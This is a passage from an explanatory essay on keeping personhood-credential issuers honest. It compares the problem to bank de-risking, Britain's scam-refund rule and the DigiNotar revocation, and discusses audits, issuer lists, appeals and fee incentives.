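Some of these customers may have given their bank a specific reason for suspicion, but evidence from banks suggests there were other reasons too. GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that 80% had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted extra regulatory scrutiny. The U.S. Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking concluded that profit was the main factor, which fits the calculation above.

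Officials have mostly responded with guidance. In 2014 the FATF told banks to judge customers case by case instead of cutting off whole classes, and the U.S. Treasury has called for more consistent supervision. Britain went further by requiring banks, for contracts made since 28 April 2026, to usually give 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain why, with exceptions for suspected crime. A customer can challenge the stated reason, but the bank still earns only $20 from the account. Guidance would work better if checking people also cost less or if banks that had checked them properly were protected.

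### Britain splits the loss between two banks

A fine goes to the government, so it doesn't repay anyone who lost money. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse many customers who were tricked into sending money to scammers.

Suppose Ben sends £10,000 to a scammer. His bank must normally refund him within five business days, though it may deduct up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, Ben gets £9,900, and his bank recovers half of that, £4,950, from the bank that received the payment. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, for transfers within the UK of up to £85,000. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it can't refuse for negligence if the customer was vulnerable and unable to protect themselves.

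Splitting the refund between the two banks gives the receiving bank, which opened the scammer's or money mule's account, more reason to look for mules. Previously it paid very little when victims got refunds. Ben also doesn't have to prove which bank's check failed, because both pay even if neither made an obvious mistake.

Victims have benefited. Before the rule, refunds depended heavily on the bank. In 2022 TSB returned 91% of the money its customers lost to these scams, while AIB returned 10%. The overall share was 67% in 2023, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In roughly the first nine months of the rule, firms returned about 88% of the money lost in the claims it covered, or around £112 million.

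It's less clear whether the rule has prevented fraud. Losses to authorised payment fraud still rose in the first half of 2025, but that total includes payments the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad, and there is no similar country without the rule to compare with. The rule may also encourage some de-risking, because a bank that has to pay when its customers turn out to be mules has a reason to turn away people who look like possible mules, such as students and new arrivals with little money.

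### One careless issuer

Suppose a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, each of which has issued two million. At four of them, 0.1% of the credentials are false, or 8,000 in all. At the fifth, 5% are false, or 100,000. The fifth issuer therefore accounts for 93% of the 108,000 false credentials. Improving the other four would hardly help, because fraudsters would still go to the fifth.

The forum would have trouble detecting a false credential, because the credential still produces a valid proof. The forum would notice only if the account misbehaved, and even then the credential could be genuine and rented out by the real person who owns it.

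In Porcelli's scheme, each token identifies its issuer. If the forum bans 4% of the sessions opened with one issuer's tokens and 0.5% of the rest, it has reason to investigate that issuer. The issuer might still not be at fault, for example if it serves a country where abusers can hire people cheaply. And nobody can trace the abuse to a particular enrolment, so the issuer can't learn which applicant fooled it or which clerk took a bribe.

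Researchers are also working on ways to hide the issuer's name to protect visitors' privacy, but hiding it would remove the forum's best clue about a careless issuer.

An issuer may be dishonest as well as careless. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could use weaknesses only it knows about to create credentials for its own use, or could become less trustworthy after a change of staff.

### What could keep issuers honest

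| Control | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Keeps out issuers with poor systems | An issuer can get worse afterwards |
| Audit | Finds weak procedures and excess credentials | Tests only the attacks the auditor tries |
| Public list of accepted issuers | Spares each website from judging every issuer | Gives power to whoever runs it |
| Removal from the list | Stops all false credentials from that issuer | Shuts out its honest holders too |
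| Legal liability | Gives the issuer a financial reason to be careful | Someone must show a loss and link it to the issuer |

Besides reading an issuer's procedures, an auditor can apply with forged documents and count how many applications succeed. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true acceptance rate for such forgeries is below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 attempts. If automation cut the cost of an attempt to 10 cents, the issuer in the earlier example would need an acceptance rate of 0.01%, and the auditor would need about 30,000 attempts to confirm it.

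Auditors can also compare the number of credentials with the number of eligible people, since issuers can publish how many people they have enrolled without naming anyone. If a region of 500,000 people has 700,000 current credentials from one issuer, something has gone wrong.

European law requires independent bodies to certify digital identity wallets. A certificate lasts up to five years, with a vulnerability check every two years. If a breach makes a wallet unreliable, the member state must suspend it, and must withdraw it if nobody fixes the problem within three months. A similar rule for issuers would at least set a deadline for fixing problems, which TD Bank's regulators lacked for years.

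The same European identity regulation makes member states and issuers of electronic identification liable for harm they cause, intentionally or negligently, by failing in their duties. The rule is stricter for firms that provide "qualified" trust services, such as the most secure electronic signatures. The law presumes these firms were at fault unless they prove otherwise, but they can limit their liability by telling customers in advance how far they can rely on a service.

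It's unclear whether a personhood token would count as one of these services, since it contains no information about the holder. Even if it did, the operator of a forum overrun by spam would have to show how much it had lost and that the issuer's negligence caused the loss. That would be very difficult without access to the enrolment records.

The British rule suggests that an issuer and a service could split the cost of abuse by a fixed formula, without proving who was at fault. For instance, the issuer might pay a small amount for each banned credential above some normal rate. The service would need to bear part of the cost, or it could profit by banning people who had done nothing wrong. This approach suits bank transfers better because the victim knows the exact amount lost, while few people could put a price on the harm from 500 fake comments.

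The certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites offer a precedent for removing an issuer. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued them, and created more than 500 false ones, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. But Dutch government websites depended on those certificates, so Microsoft delayed the update that blocked them in the Netherlands to give the government time to switch.

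A personhood issuer could become just as hard to remove. If the forum drops the fifth issuer in the example, it removes 100,000 false credentials but also shuts out 1.9 million real people, or 19 for each false one. It might instead lower the issuer's quota or give holders a few months to enrol with another issuer. But if no other issuer accepts refugees' papers, removing this one may leave refugees with nowhere to enrol, which would be de-risking on a larger scale.

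False certificates are also easier to detect than false personhood credentials. Browser makers now require public logs of certificates, so Google can look for any that someone else has obtained in its name. A log of personhood credentials would help much less, because a credential for an invented person has no rightful owner to notice and complain.

### Who runs the list?

Porcelli leaves open whether there should be one European list of accepted issuers, a list for each country, or a list for each website. Whoever ran a single list could remove a careless issuer everywhere within hours, but could also cut off millions of people by mistake, favour a friendly company, or yield to a government that objected to an issuer enrolling undocumented immigrants.

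If each website kept its own list of trusted issuers, the power to exclude an issuer would be spread out, but most small websites would probably copy a big company's list. Adler and colleagues suggest that a consortium of governments and other organisations could govern issuers. Their model is ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names and gives several groups a formal role. Whoever runs such a list should have to publish their criteria, warn an issuer before removing it except in an emergency, and accept independent review.

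Each website would still have to choose between reaching more people and keeping out more duplicates. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for issuers that serve different groups, such as residents of two states. Accepting both issuers lets more people in, and few people could qualify for both credentials.

### Appeals

How someone can appeal depends on who made the mistake.

| What went wrong | Who can fix it | What makes it hard |
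|---|---|---|
| The issuer rejected genuine papers | The issuer, after a person reviews them | The applicant may have no better evidence |
| A biometric search matched the applicant to someone else | The issuer | It must keep enough data to compare the two people |
| Someone revoked the credential by mistake | The issuer or the state | The issuer may not know which credential belonged to whom |
| A website banned the holder unfairly | The website | The holder has to prove they are the person it banned |

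The last problem is the easiest to solve without giving up privacy. If the website uses a nullifier, Ana can prove that she controls the banned pseudonym and argue her case without giving her name. Porcelli's current tokens don't allow this.

Mistaken revocation is harder. An issuer can protect privacy by recording that it has used Ana's ID number without recording which credential it gave her. But if she loses her credential, the issuer can't tell which one to cancel before giving her another. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes or a small hardware key that she could use to prove which credential is hers. They also point out that short validity periods limit the harm, since she could soon renew, and that she might get a credential from another issuer in the meantime.

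NIST's standard requires identity-check providers to give applicants an easily found way to complain, but this leaves the provider judging its own work. British bank customers can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order a bank to pay compensation. An independent body could do the same for credentials. Wrongful refusals would then cost the issuer money, a cost banks rarely face when they de-risk.

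### What issuers are paid for

An issuer that earns a fee for each enrolment gains from accepting almost anyone. Suppose the fee is $2, and authorities trace only one false credential in 1,000 back to the issuer. A penalty of F dollars for each traced credential then costs the issuer an average of F/1,000 for each false one. If an applicant has a chance p of being false, accepting them pays when

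$2 > p × F/1,000.

| Penalty for each traced credential | The issuer rejects an applicant if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | Never, since even a certain fraud pays |
| $4,000 | 50% |
| $20,000 | 10% |
| $200,000 | 1% |

An issuer that faces only a low penalty for false credentials will readily enrol impostors, but a very high penalty will lead it to refuse anyone whose documents look slightly unusual, much as banks do. The right penalty is hard to choose when credentials are unlinkable, because nobody knows how many false ones go untraced.

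Paying staff or contractors for each person they enrol gives them the same temptation. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that World's local operators earned commissions for the people they signed up.

Adler and colleagues warn that linking a cryptocurrency to a credential can create complex financial relationships between issuers and holders. If investors value the token by the number of verified people, a false enrolment can raise its price just as a real one does, at least until someone notices. Free tokens also give applicants a reason to try to enrol twice. But the token could lose much of its value if websites stopped trusting the credential, so token owners also have a reason to protect the credential's reputation. That reason is stronger when outsiders are more likely to discover false enrolments.

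Charging websites instead of applicants, as World plans to do, helps only if the websites want strict checks. A social network that sells advertising may prefer a lenient issuer that lets it report more users. Adler and colleagues note speculation that some platforms tolerate AI-run accounts because these accounts raise user numbers.

A government or consortium could instead give issuers a fixed budget, plus extra money for each difficult case they investigate, whether they accept or refuse the applicant. That would remove the reward for accepting applicants and make it less costly to consider a refugee's unusual papers. But the budget would have to grow with the number of applicants, or the issuer would skimp on checks, as TD Bank did.
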